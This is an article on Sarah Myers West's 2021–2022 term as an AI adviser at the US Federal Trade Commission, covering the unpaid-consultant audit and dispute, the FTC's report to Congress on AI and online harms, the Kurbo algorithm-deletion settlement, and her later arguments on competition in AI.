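# Sarah Myers West as senior adviser on AI at the US Federal Trade Commission, 2021–2022

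## The appointment and the agency West joined

Sarah Myers West is a communication scholar who studies the technology industry and co-directs the AI Now Institute, which researches AI and corporate power. From late 2021 until about the end of 2022 she advised the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and, alongside the Justice Department, antitrust law. Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, had recruited West, Meredith Whittaker and Amba Kak from AI Now as its first advisers on artificial intelligence. Much of an adviser's work at a law enforcement agency is confidential. The public documents about the appointment mostly concern the three advisers as a group, with only a few lines about West alone.

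### What the FTC can do

Five commissioners head the FTC and set policy together. One of them, the chair, also appoints and supervises the staff, and the others have a say only over the heads of major units. This division dates from a 1950 reorganisation plan, as Khan explained in the FTC's reply to a group of Republican senators. Khan could therefore take West on without asking the other commissioners.

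Turning an adviser's idea into FTC policy was harder because it took a majority of the commissioners, and Khan's party did not have one for the first months of West's term. Rohit Chopra, a Democrat, had left in October 2021 to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which left two Democrats and two Republicans until Alvaro Bedoya took the fifth seat in May 2022. Senator Ted Cruz later questioned Khan about the vacancy in *Questions for the Record* (Khan, 2022).

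Most of the agency's work rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which empowers it to prevent "unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The second part of that phrase covers consumer protection. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something relevant to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. These rules can protect workers as well as shoppers. In February 2021 Amazon agreed to return more than $61 million after the FTC charged it with misleading its Flex delivery drivers and diverting their tips, a case that Khan cited as an example of protecting workers. The agency's authority is limited over non-profit organisations, for instance, and does not extend to noncommercial speech.

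The other half, unfair methods of competition, covers ways a firm shuts rivals out instead of outperforming them. The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, and the two divide cases largely by which knows the industry better. Both can also challenge mergers. In July 2022, during West's term, the FTC went to federal court in California to stop Meta from buying Within Unlimited, a maker of virtual-reality fitness software. The FTC can also try a merger case in-house. An administrative law judge at the agency hears it first, the losing side can appeal to the commissioners, and a federal court of appeals may then review their decision. The FTC's case against the gene-sequencing company Illumina, over its purchase of the cancer-test maker GRAIL, was partway through this process in the autumn of 2022.

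Section 6(b) of the same act lets the FTC compel companies to hand over information without first accusing them of breaking the law. The agency was already using this power for a study when West arrived. In December 2020 it had ordered nine social media and video streaming companies to explain how they collect and profit from personal data and how they use algorithms.

None of these powers mentions AI, but they apply to AI products as they do to any others, for example when a maker deceives customers or buys up a rival to keep it from competing. To apply them, the agency needs someone who understands the product. Khan told senators that FTC staff had looked for areas where the agency lacked expertise and had then approached people known for their knowledge of them. Many of the people they took on were technologists with a background in AI or computing.

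### Khan's chairmanship

President Biden made Khan chair in June 2021. She had previously worked at the FTC as a legal fellow, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), the business lobby, later demanded the agency's records about that job. In 2017 she had written that antitrust enforcers had weakened their own field by asking mainly whether prices had gone up and no longer asking how power was distributed in the economy. She applied the point to technology platforms in a 2018 law review article, arguing that firms that control the channels through which others sell can squeeze the businesses that depend on them. In her 2022 answers to senators, Khan listed ways such a "gatekeeper" can use its position, including raising fees, demanding valuable data, buying potential rivals and favouring its own products.

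People on several sides saw Khan's arrival as a turn against the largest technology firms, or at least as a break with the agency's habits. Competition Policy International's *FTC Chair Lina Khan Appoints Antitrust Chief* described her first staff choices, in June 2021, as coming amid one of the most radical shifts in the FTC's history. All three appointees had advised Chopra. Holly Vedova became acting director of the bureau that enforces antitrust law, Sam Levine became acting director of the one that handles privacy and consumer fraud, and Erie Meyer became chief technologist. In August 2022, Meta (2022) petitioned for Khan to step aside from judging its purchase of Within. A federal judge had already ruled that her earlier statements and jobs did not bar her from the decision to file a complaint against the company. Meta argued that filing a complaint is a prosecutor's decision and that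 judging a case calls for more impartiality. The Washington Times (2022) reported that at a Senate hearing the following month, Democrats largely supported Khan, while Republicans complained that she had moved the agency far to the left and was endangering its bipartisan tradition.

Khan's interest in technologists follows from her view of gatekeepers. She told the senators that a shift to a new generation of technology can open up a market, so the FTC has to make sure that the dominant firms of the old generation do not use illegal tactics to stay dominant in the next one. She was speaking generally and did not mention West or AI Now, but her reasoning explains why an antitrust reformer would want people who had spent years studying who owns and profits from AI.

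### The announcement of 19 November 2021

The FTC announced the appointments on 19 November 2021, in a release that introduced five newcomers to its Office of Policy Planning. That office helps the commissioners develop long-range policy on competition and consumer protection. According to the agency's description, which eight senators quoted in a letter (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2022), it also advises staff on cases that raise new or complex questions.

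| Adviser | Title in the FTC's release | Previous post |
|---|---|---|
| Olivier Sylvain | Senior Advisor on Technology to the Chair | Professor of law, Fordham University |
| Meredith Whittaker | Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence to the Chair | Faculty director, AI Now Institute, New York University |
| Amba Kak | a Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence | Director of global policy, AI Now Institute |
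| Sarah Myers West | a Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence | Research scholar, AI Now Institute |
| John Kwoka | Chief Economist to the Chair | Professor of economics, Northeastern University |

The first four joined what the FTC called an "informal AI Strategy Group", to work with the agency's chief technology officer, technologists and policy experts and advise on emerging technology. The release does not list separate duties for each of them. Kwoka was to work with competition economists and lawyers on a new approach to merger review. The release assigned West only to the AI group, but her later AI Now Institute biography describes her work on both competition and consumer protection matters.

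On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the hires as a likely sign of more regulatory attention to AI, especially facial recognition. Bedoya, whom the president had by then nominated as a commissioner, was also an expert on facial recognition. Of the three advisers, Kak had the background that best matched this prediction. Her recent research covered ways to hold the users of algorithms to account and the regulation of biometrics, technology that identifies people by their faces or other bodily features. Short accounts of the period often leave Kak out, though she held the same title as West and had more direct policy experience. A lawyer by training, she had worked on data privacy and network neutrality policy for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Sylvain, the only one of the three from outside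 AI Now, was an expert on data protection law and on Section 230, the statute that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

Whittaker was the best known of them. She had founded a research group at Google and helped to lead the 2018 walkout by the company's employees before becoming a public critic of the AI industry. She was also the only one of the three whose AI title ended in "to the Chair". Press accounts confused the titles almost immediately. ExecutiveGov (2021) described all three women as the chair's senior advisers on AI. A copy of the release at Competition Policy International matches the FTC's page except that it lists West as only "an Advisor", while Kak is still a senior one. The FTC most likely corrected its text after others had copied it. West's later biographies all use the senior title, as the FTC's own page does now.

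It is hard to tell how much the words "to the Chair" meant in practice. In the FTC's reply to the senators, which dealt with unpaid advisers, Khan named only two whom she had overseen directly, Kwoka and the law professor Spencer Waller. She said the chief technologist, her chief of staff and the director of the Office of Policy Planning, Elizabeth Wilkins, had overseen the technologists. For West, the chief technologist would have been Stephanie Nguyen, who had been acting in the post since October 2021, as the FTC noted when it made her appointment permanent. So West probably had at least one manager between herself and Khan. This is an inference from Khan's description of the technologists as a group, and it does not rule out regular contact between the two.

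West has a doctorate from the University of Southern California's Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism and master's degrees in communication and public diplomacy. At AI Now she had studied technology's effects on labour, how to hold online platforms accountable, and the history and political economy of the technology industry (how it came to make its money and what power it gained by doing so). She had testified before the New York City Council and presented her research at venues including the Internet Governance Forum and the National Human Genome Research Institute. The FTC's biography of her lists no earlier post in government or at a technology company, whereas Whittaker had worked at Google and Kwoka had previously worked at the FTC. West brought the agency her research on the technology industry, but she was neither a lawyer nor an economist, the two professions that dominate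 antitrust work.

### When West served

The release gives no starting date. Whittaker had confirmed her own move on 3 November 2021, more than two weeks before the FTC announced it, according to The Verge's *Googler who helped lead 2018 walkout is joining the FTC* (2021). West may also have arranged her move before the announcement, but the earliest document dates from November 2021. An FTC report of June 2022 names her as an adviser, and the agency reportedly amended the written summary of her duties that August.

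The best evidence for when West's term ended comes from West herself. In *Confronting Tech Power*, AI Now's annual report, Kak and Myers West (2023) wrote that ChatGPT appeared "during the last month of our time at the FTC". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the two must have left between that day and the last days of December. GBH's *Amba Kak*, a biography on the Boston public broadcaster's site, also puts the end of Kak's term in 2022. West's biographies at AI Now and Tech Policy Press mention her term without dating it. None of these sources gives her last day. If she began around the time of the announcement, she served twelve or thirteen months.

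Whittaker's time at the FTC was probably shorter. In *A Message from Signal's New President*, posted on 6 September 2022, she announced that she would become president of the encrypted messaging service Signal on 12 September. Her FTC appointment may have ended then or somewhat earlier, but the new job alone does not establish the date, because the FTC let its outside advisers hold other posts. Her biography at the Internet Governance Forum records only that she completed a term.

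The three were soon working together again. Kak and Myers West wrote *Confronting Tech Power*, published on 11 April 2023, and Whittaker was one of four people who contributed research and editing. They interpret the FTC's invitation as recognition that AI was becoming central to digital markets and that regulators had to watch for harm to consumers and competition. They add that their months in government "helped clarify the path for the work ahead". They do not describe there what they worked on at the agency.

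## What an outside adviser was allowed to do

West's authority at the FTC depended on her type of appointment rather than her title. She was very probably an unpaid "consultant" or "expert". Such appointees may advise an agency, but they may not set its policy or manage its staff. The FTC's use of them became a political dispute in August 2022, and most of what the public knows about West's duties comes from papers the agency gave Congress in response.

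### The legal category

Federal agencies can take on consultants and experts under 5 U.S.C. § 3109 and its regulations, 5 C.F.R. part 304. Khan quoted the regulations' definitions in the FTC's reply to Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican. A consultant has broad administrative, professional or technical knowledge and gives advice, temporarily or from time to time, on questions that a federal official raises. An expert has unusual skill in one field and carries out a difficult task, such as adapting advanced methods to develop a complex software system. West, who came to advise on AI in general, fits the definition of a consultant more easily, but the FTC used the same form for both.

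Either kind of adviser can work unpaid if they waive any claim to pay in writing before they start. An unpaid adviser is still a federal employee or a "special government employee", a category for temporary service, so federal ethics law applies.

The regulations also bar consultants and experts from managing or supervising, making final decisions on substantive policy, or taking a place in the agency's chain of command. Experts may, however, lead the team on the specific project for which the agency hired them. Neither group may do the work of regular employees or fill in when the agency is short of staff.

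### Advice and government decisions

These limits rest on the idea of an "inherently governmental function", meaning work that only government officials should do because it exercises public authority. Deciding what a regulation requires is one example, but researching the options for it is not. The FTC's internal manual similarly forbids consultants to make policy or management decisions. It allows the agency to use them for specialised opinions, outside points of view, news of industry and university research, and the prestige that a noted expert lends to an important project.

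Khan's reply to Lee describes how the FTC applied this to its unpaid advisers as a group:

| Work the advisers could do | Work they could not do |
|---|---|
| Advise on policy through issue memos, research and strategic discussions | Determine policy, including the content and application of regulations |
| Help case teams by summarising technical research, reviewing documents and putting questions to engineers at target companies | Take over continuing work that belongs to regular employees |
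| Help plan information sessions for staff | Manage or supervise staff |

The activities in the left-hand column can carry a good deal of influence. An adviser can affect what investigators look for next by questioning a company's engineers, and which options the commissioners see by writing a memo. Khan relied on White House budget office guidance that allows contractors this kind of influence as long as an official can override them. The same guidance warns against work so extensive, or so close to the agency's final product, that officials no longer really make the decision. By that test, whether an adviser wrote a first draft matters less than how much the officials who received it thought for themselves.

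That guidance was written for contractors, as was the federal purchasing rule that Lee and seven other Republican senators cited in their letter (Senator Lee's office, 2022). Khan maintained that the advisers were employees, but argued that the FTC met the contractor standard anyway. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether the agency had followed that standard, and much less about what it required.

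### West's duties before and after August 2022

For each consultant or expert, the agency fills in Form 189, the FTC's *Justification and Approval of Employment of Expert/Consultant*, which includes a "Summary of Duties". The official who signs it certifies that the person will do only the work described there, will not perform or supervise "operating functions" and has no conflict of interest. A form from April 2022 covers Andrea Matwyshyn, a law and engineering professor at Penn State who joined the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection without a salary. She was to work mainly on the agency's study of social media and video streaming companies and to lead research on fraud. The form also gave her "an integral role in the Commission's strategic direction", though she was not allowed to make policy.

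Fox News reported the wording of West's own form and compared the versions from before and after it was amended. According to Fox, the FTC first took on West and Kak for technical and advisory work, with no mention of enforcement. In August 2022 it amended their job descriptions to include "supporting Bureau staff on cases and enforcement matters". They were also to work closely with staff and leaders, offering insights into new technology and market trends that could lead to enforcement. The FTC's bureaus investigate companies and bring cases, so the new text connected two advisers in a policy office to the agency's law enforcement work.

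Khan told Lee that she was attaching a Form 189 and an amended summary of duties for every unpaid consultant or expert. Her description of the amended summaries contains almost the same phrases that Fox quotes for West. Khan also wrote that all of these consultants and experts except Matwyshyn worked in the Office of Policy Planning, as West did. West was therefore very probably unpaid, although the FTC's announcement of her appointment did not mention pay.

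The amendment's practical effect is less clear. West may have started to help with cases in August 2022, or the FTC may have been recording work she already did. The second seems more likely, because the inspector general had just told the agency to document its advisers' work properly, and the FTC rewrote the whole group's descriptions. The new versions also added protection for the agency by stating that each adviser would support policy development without determining policy, supervising anyone or doing the regular staff's continuing work.

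### The inspector general's audit

The rewriting followed the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the FTC’s Unpaid Consultant and Expert Program* (2022), dated 1 August. The inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, examined whether the FTC had hired and overseen its unpaid advisers in line with federal and agency requirements, over a period beginning in October 2020. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022) reported that the practice began late in the Trump administration and that Khan expanded it in 2021.

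The FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) summarises two findings. The programme lacked a comprehensive system of controls, and the FTC found and chose its advisers without uniformity or transparency across the agency. The inspector general made three recommendations:

- write a policy that requires a documented scope of work for each adviser, explains which activities the rules allow and tells candidates about both before they start;
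- sign an individual employment agreement with each adviser that sets out the role and its restrictions;
- adopt standard procedures for deciding which positions the agency needs and for recruiting people to fill them.

Khan told Lee that the FTC would revise its manual and hiring procedures. The FTC Office of Inspector General now lists the recommendations on scope of work and employment agreements as closed.

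The audit also criticised how the FTC described the jobs in the forms. In a passage the senators quoted, it found that the language in several forms came close to describing a "policy" function reserved for federal employees. The audit examined a programme and made no finding of misconduct by West.

Later counts of the unpaid staff differed. Bloomberg's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* reported 17 unpaid FTC workers since October 2020. Lee's letter referred to 14 unpaid consultants or experts in the Office of Policy Planning, but Khan replied that only nine were consultants or experts. Three others were on loan from other federal agencies, one was a Presidential Management Fellow, and one was on a temporary assignment under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from outside the federal government. Khan's list had ten consultants or experts, probably the same nine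 plus Matwyshyn.

### The critics' case and the FTC's answers

Lee was the most prominent critic. In September 2022 he said that "far-left activists" were driving antitrust enforcement and called the consultants "inexcusable conflicts of interest", according to The Washington Times (2022). House Republicans sent Khan their own letter in October. Critics claimed that the advisers worked for free, that the FTC recruited them privately, that they came from groups with the same donors and that they worked too close to enforcement.

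In written questions to Khan, Senator Ted Cruz argued that an unpaid adviser has to earn a living elsewhere, and that someone who depends on an outside group cannot be objective. Khan answered that the law allows unpaid service and that ethics staff reviewed each adviser before the appointment began. Advisers filed confidential financial disclosures, received ethics training and could not take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. These rules cover financial conflicts but do not screen out strong opinions about how the government should treat technology companies. When Cruz asked whether Khan would also accept unpaid consultants from the oil industry, she replied only that the same ethics rules would apply.

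Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, objected to free labour for a different reason. In RealClearMarkets' *Beware of Unpaid Consultants In Federal Agencies* (2023), he argued that it lets an agency grow beyond the budget Congress has set. Ethics reviews do not resolve that objection, and neither of the audit's findings addresses it. Steidler also linked the advisers to a survey in which FTC employees' confidence in their leaders' honesty fell between 2020 and 2022. The agency changed leadership and direction in those years, so the survey is weak evidence about the advisers.

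The audit most strongly supports the complaint about recruitment. Khan confirmed that the FTC had not advertised the positions but maintained that approaching people directly followed the regulations. The inspector general did not dispute the agency's right to use outside experts, but found the selection process inconsistent and not transparent enough within the agency. That criticism is narrower than the senators' point about public notice.

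Fox News made the most detailed argument about donors. AI Now's website listed its funders as the Ford Foundation, George Soros's Open Society Foundations, and the Omidyar Network and Luminate, both connected to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Soros, Omidyar and Ford networks had also supported the Open Markets Institute, where Khan once worked. Fox added that two more AI Now staff members, Alejandro Calcaño and Varoon Mathur, had advised the FTC, and that everyone then on AI Now's team page had done so at some point. Fox used a staff list from about a year after West left the agency, so its claim does not show that the whole institute moved to the FTC at the same time.

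The FTC declined to comment to Fox. Khan had already told Cruz that most of the advisers' employers were universities or other non-profits, and that she knew of no partisan activities by them. Fox's evidence shows that the groups shared funders and that people moved between them and the agency. It does not show that a donor gave instructions or that West made a decision to benefit one, and neither of the audit's findings concerns donors. But the staff ties raise a fair question about the range of advice Khan was getting. The FTC's manual recommends seeking outside points of view to guard against narrow judgment, and three AI advisers from the same institute were likely to share many views.

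The concern about enforcement bears most directly on West because of the August 2022 amendment. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Oversight Republicans Question FTC Over Use of Unpaid Consultants* (2022) stressed that the FTC had few controls to keep advisers away from prohibited work, and the audit supports that point. Khan answered that advisers may help a case team and that FTC managers supervised them. Advisers could see confidential information when their duties required it, but they signed nondisclosure agreements, used agency computers and had to return official documents when they left. Those safeguards protect companies under investigation, but they also make it hard for anyone outside the FTC to check what an adviser did on a case. Khan also defended the practice to the House Republicans, but *Khan defends use of unpaid consultants* (Murphy, 2022) reported that she did not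 hand over all the documents they wanted about communications with the president.

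## The FTC's AI work and West's documented part in it

Of the four pieces of work below, only the report to Congress names West. Her duties were broad enough to cover almost anything the FTC did about AI during her term, so they do not show that she worked on a particular report or case. A document that names her is much better evidence. The link to her is weak if an action only happened during her term, and weaker if the agency had started it before she arrived.

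| FTC action | Date | Link to West |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge to Nvidia's purchase of Arm | December 2021 to February 2022 | Same months only; the FTC sued 13 days after announcing her appointment |
| Settlement with WW International and Kurbo | March 2022 | Same months only; the case reached the commissioners before she was appointed |
| Report to Congress on AI and online harms | June 2022 | The acknowledgements name her |
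| Notice on commercial surveillance rules | August 2022 | Fits her duties as a policy adviser; no known source gives her a part |

### The report on AI and online harms

The FTC sent *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation* to Congress on 16 June 2022. The acknowledgements name West, Kak and Sylvain, but in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation* (2022), Khan thanked Michael Atleson of the Bureau of Consumer Protection for "primarily authoring" the report. She credited the research and interviews to the bureau's Division of Advertising Practices. West worked elsewhere in the agency, in the Office of Policy Planning.

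Congress had asked for the report in the 2021 Appropriations Act. It told the FTC to examine whether and how AI could help to find, remove or otherwise deal with a list of online harms, and to recommend laws that would advance the use of AI against them. *FTC Issues Report On Using AI to Address Online Harms* (Hendrix, 2022) recounts that the list included scams, deepfakes, fake reviews, opioid sales, child sexual exploitation, hate crimes, terrorist use of platforms and election disinformation. Khan pointed out that several of these fall outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

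The FTC's report urged "great caution" about using automated moderation tools. Such a tool typically learns from examples that people have labelled, then estimates whether a new post resembles the harmful ones. According to the FTC, these tools go wrong when the examples are unrepresentative or mislabelled, when a new kind of abuse appears, or when a post's meaning depends on context. For instance, a filter for incitement to violence may also block posts in which members of the threatened group discuss how to respond. The tools can also reproduce their developers' biases, and the report gave examples of discrimination against legally protected groups.

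The FTC was also worried about data collection. These tools need a great deal of data, and companies have a reason to collect still more to make them more accurate. A law meant to protect people online could therefore encourage platforms to watch people more closely.

The legal news service JD Supra noted that the FTC, in its report, found AI effective against harms that a tool can recognise without context, such as illegal goods for sale and child sexual abuse imagery. Harassment and disinformation are much harder to detect, because the same words can be abuse in one conversation and a quotation or a joke in another.

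Most of the recommendations concern how to use platforms' existing tools. The FTC wanted people to oversee automated systems, but warned that adding moderators is not enough and should not let operators escape blame. It called for more transparency, including audits, protection for auditors and employees, and access to platform data for outside researchers. It also discussed measures that do not depend on a machine judging each post correctly, such as "circuit breakers" that slow content that is going viral, tools that let users filter what they see, and ways to establish where content came from.

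The FTC advised Congress against laws that require or pressure companies to use AI to detect harmful content, partly because some might violate the First Amendment. It preferred laws that make platforms more transparent and accountable, and it asked legislators to consider how they define a harm, which companies a law covers and what effects it has offline.

The report also argued that mandating automated tools could harm competition by favouring the few platforms able to afford them. A large platform already has the engineers, computing power and years of labelled posts, while a smaller one would have to build all this from scratch or buy it, perhaps from a larger rival. A safety law could then protect the dominant firms from new competitors. West worked on both consumer protection and competition, which this argument joins, but an acknowledgement does not show which ideas she contributed.

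The commissioners voted 4–1 to send the report to Congress. Noah Phillips, a Republican, dissented, mainly because of how the agency had conducted the study. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms Did Not ...* (2022), he said Congress had given the FTC 12 months, which the agency had used for "a kind of literature review". Phillips wanted interviews with market participants or surveys, and a serious comparison of the costs and benefits of using AI. He also objected to the "quantity of self-reference" in the report.

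Khan said that staff had carried out "extensive interviews with stakeholders, including government partners". She and Phillips may both have been right, because Phillips was mainly asking for the experience of companies and individuals who use AI against online harms, and Khan did not say how many interviewees fitted that description. The acknowledgements do not resolve the question, because West, Kak and Sylvain had come from outside the agency but were scholars of technology and by then worked for the FTC.

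Christine Wilson, the other Republican, voted for the report and wrote a concurring statement. According to JD Supra's *The 13th Public Commission Meeting*, she had concerns about parts of it, including the discussion of misinformation, but strongly supported its advice against laws that require or pressure companies to use AI detection. Even Phillips broadly agreed that caution was sensible. Among the Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter stressed the risk of discrimination, and Alvaro Bedoya described both useful applications of machine learning and the tendency of language tools to make mistakes.

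This breadth of agreement makes West's influence on the text harder to identify. Much of the report resembles AI Now's earlier arguments, particularly about the link between AI and data collection. But Hendrix described it as "a consensus of sorts" among civil society groups and academic researchers, so Atleson could have found the same ideas in many places. If the report was largely a literature review, as Phillips complained, a research scholar like West could have helped a great deal. The acknowledgements don't show whether she did or only commented on one draft.

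### WW/Kurbo and algorithm deletion

A report to Congress does not bind companies. At the same meeting, Phillips complained that the FTC had issued seven policy statements in 12 months, and said he would rather it built cases and took them to court. The FTC had done so in March 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The settlement required the companies to destroy algorithms as well as data.

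Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight that recorded their food, activity and weight along with names, email addresses and birth dates. The FTC's children's privacy rule requires such a service to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. In announcing the settlement, the FTC (2022) alleged that the app's sign-up process encouraged younger children to say they were over 13. Hundreds of users did so and later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, yet kept their access until FTC staff contacted the companies. Kurbo revised the process in 2020 but still had no way to check whether people who signed up as parents were parents. It also kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked the company to delete it.

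The companies agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The deletion part of the order works in this way:

1. The companies identify the personal information they collected from children without proper notice and parental consent.
2. They destroy it, unless a parent has since agreed that they may keep it.
3. They trace what they made with the data, which the order calls "affected work product". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's account, explains that this includes models and algorithms.
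4. They destroy those as well.

The last two steps are included because a company can keep benefiting from data after deleting it, through a model trained on that data. Suppose a company illegally uses children's records to train a model that predicts which users will stop dieting. If it deletes only the records, it still profits from the model's predictions. Destroying the model ends that profit and may cost the company far more than the fine.

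The order also covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley. A company therefore cannot keep a model by showing that most of its training data was lawful. But the remedy depends on the company knowing which data went into which model, and an outsider would find that hard to check.

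According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, the settlement was the first use of this remedy under the children's privacy law. The FTC had already used it in other kinds of case, so West did not bring the idea to the agency. In May 2021, six months before her appointment, the FTC finalised a settlement that made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures.

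The vote count suggests that she did not help to start the Kurbo case either. The commissioners voted 5–0 to refer the complaint to the Justice Department, which filed it in court. But the FTC had only four commissioners when the court approved the order on 3 March 2022, because Chopra's old seat was still empty. The fifth vote must have been Chopra's, so the complaint had reached the commissioners before the FTC announced West's appointment. Lawyers may have negotiated some of the settlement's terms after that, and an AI adviser could have helped them, but no known source shows that West did.

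### The notice on commercial surveillance

The Kurbo order applied to two companies. To set privacy requirements across the economy, the FTC would have had to write a rule. In June 2022 it signalled that it intended to begin writing one on privacy and AI, as Privacy World's *FTC Signals Intention to Begin Rulemaking on Privacy and AI* (2022) reported. On 11 August it published an advance notice, which asks the public for evidence before the agency drafts a rule. The notice covered weak data security and "commercial surveillance", the FTC's term for the business of collecting, analysing and profiting from information about people.

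The notice put 95 questions to the public. Several were about automated decisions:

- How common are errors in these systems, how should anyone measure them, and are some of them inevitable?
- If they are, what are the costs and benefits of letting companies use automated decisions for housing, credit and jobs?
- Do companies trust the results more than they should?
- How widespread is algorithmic discrimination by race, sex or age, and what should the FTC do about it?

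The FTC also asked whether a rule should expressly list algorithm deletion among its remedies. Any company that broke such a rule could then have faced the penalty used in the Kurbo case.

The commissioners approved the notice 3–2, with Phillips and Wilson against, so it depended on Bedoya's vote. The FTC had not published a proposed rule by the time Khan left the agency in January 2025, in large part because of the procedure required. To make a rule of this kind, the FTC has to show that the unfair or deceptive practice is prevalent, publish a draft, offer the public a hearing and defend the result against lawsuits. The notice, which contained 95 questions on topics ranging from children's data to targeted advertising, was a very early step in that process.

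Of the actions that do not name West, this notice best fits her job. She advised on AI in the agency's policy office and had been there for about nine months when the notice appeared. Someone probably asked the AI advisers about the questions on automated decisions, but this is an inference from her job description, and it applies equally to Kak. The FTC rewrote West's duties in the same month, but the new wording concerned enforcement, so it is not further evidence that she worked on the notice.

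### Nvidia and Arm

The FTC's challenge to Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm is the clearest example from these months of competition law applied to the hardware behind AI. Nvidia designs the chips most widely used to train AI models. Arm, a British company, designs processor technology and licenses it to other chipmakers, including Nvidia's rivals. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm in a deal then worth $40 billion, and the FTC sued to block it on 2 December 2021.

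The FTC's case concerned Nvidia's control over a supplier that its competitors depended on. It did not rest on the loss of a direct rival, because the two companies mostly did not sell competing products. Once it owned Arm, Nvidia could have given those competitors worse access to new designs or charged them more. It could also have learned their plans, because Arm's customers share confidential information with it while developing chips. Nvidia would also have had less reason to let Arm pursue inventions that helped other chipmakers but hurt Nvidia. The FTC expected harm in networking chips for data centres, processors for cloud computing and computer systems that assist drivers.

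Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022, before the case went to trial, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theory. Regulators in Britain and the European Union had also been investigating the deal, so the FTC cannot take all the credit for ending it.

The theory closely matches what Khan had written about gatekeepers, and West later took up a similar question in her own work. But she can't have had much of a role in preparing the complaint, because a merger investigation of this size takes many months and the FTC sued 13 days after it announced her appointment. She could have advised on the case in the roughly ten weeks before Nvidia dropped the deal, but there is no known evidence that she did.

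### Credits in the FTC's 2023 posts

In February 2023, after West had left, the FTC announced a new Office of Technology to help with investigations, lawsuits and policy. In the blog post announcing it, *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, the agency said it could no longer rely only on engaging experts case by case and needed to build up its own. It cited the June 2022 report on AI and the August 2022 notice on commercial surveillance as examples of work that required them.

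The post thanks "current and alumni FTC technologists" for laying the foundations. It also names 21 colleagues who reviewed the text, including two with an AI Now background: Varoon Mathur, whom Fox News had listed among the AI Now staff who advised the FTC, and Rashida Richardson, a legal scholar who had directed AI Now's policy research. West, Kak and Whittaker are not on the list. The general thanks may include them, although the FTC had called them advisers, not technologists. Mathur and Richardson are credited only with reviewing the post, which is too little to show that AI Now designed the new office.

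In June 2023 the FTC published a staff post on competition in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The post identified data, skilled people and computing power as essential inputs, and warned that companies which control them might use unlawful tactics to hold back competitors. ChatGPT had appeared only in the last month of West's term, so she was no longer on the staff when the agency did most of its thinking about that market, or when it began a study of AI partnerships in 2024.

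### What West has said about the work

West has said little in public about her work at the FTC, and the nondisclosure agreements that advisers signed would have kept her from discussing confidential cases. Her most specific known comment is about algorithm deletion. In July 2023 the news site Cyberscoop described her as a former FTC adviser in an article on the remedy. In the passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces on its website, West said that deletion "really gets to the core of what is a common practice" among technology companies, namely using large amounts of data for purposes other than the one they obtained it for.

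That describes the Everalbum case better than the Kurbo one. Everalbum's users had uploaded pictures for storage, and the company used some of those pictures to develop facial recognition. Kurbo's offence was collecting children's data without their parents' consent. Deletion suits both cases because each company built something with data it had no right to use in that way. West was giving her opinion of the remedy, and she does not claim in the quoted passage to have worked on either case.

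Later that month she told MIT Technology Review that starting with existing laws was the more straightforward way to regulate AI. The FTC had taken that approach throughout her term, using a children's privacy rule against Kurbo and merger law against Nvidia. Its one attempt at a broad new rule never got past the stage of asking questions.

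## West's competition case about AI, and what it owes to the FTC

In the six months after leaving the FTC, West made the same argument about AI in three publications. She argues that large-scale AI depends on computing power, data and scarce talent, that a few companies control these resources, and that they are extending their control by investing in AI start-ups. She wants competition authorities to act early, using the laws they already have.

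West made the broadest version of her case in *Confronting Tech Power*, an April 2023 report in which she and Kak called for "bright-line rules and structural curbs" and for public policy that helps workers organise. They also wanted regulators to drop popular measures that leave the balance of power unchanged. One chapter is about moving beyond audits of algorithms, according to the contents list in NISO's *AI Now 2023 Landscape Report (Policy)* (2023). Six days after the report came out, the Financial Times ran West's article "Competition Authorities Need to Move Fast and Break up AI".

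The most detailed version came in June 2023, in reply to an FTC request for comments on cloud computing. Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, cited the Financial Times article for the points that control of data and computing gives the cloud companies market power and that the FTC should prosecute anti-competitive conduct aggressively. The AI Now Institute credited Jai Vipra, a research fellow, rather than West, with leading the work.

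### What large-scale AI needs

AI researchers had found that models become more capable as developers train them with more computing power and data. Vipra and Myers West concluded that companies with the most computing power would have a lasting lead. They cited an estimate of $40 million for the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and noted that trial and error would have added to the cost. Older chips are a poor substitute, because a state-of-the-art AI chip is usually 33 times more cost-effective.

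Talent is also scarce because few engineers know how to get the most out of expensive hardware, and much of what they know is hard to learn from a textbook. Developers were running out of usable text on the public web, which made private collections of data more valuable. Google, for instance, owns YouTube and could also draw on Gmail and Google Drive.

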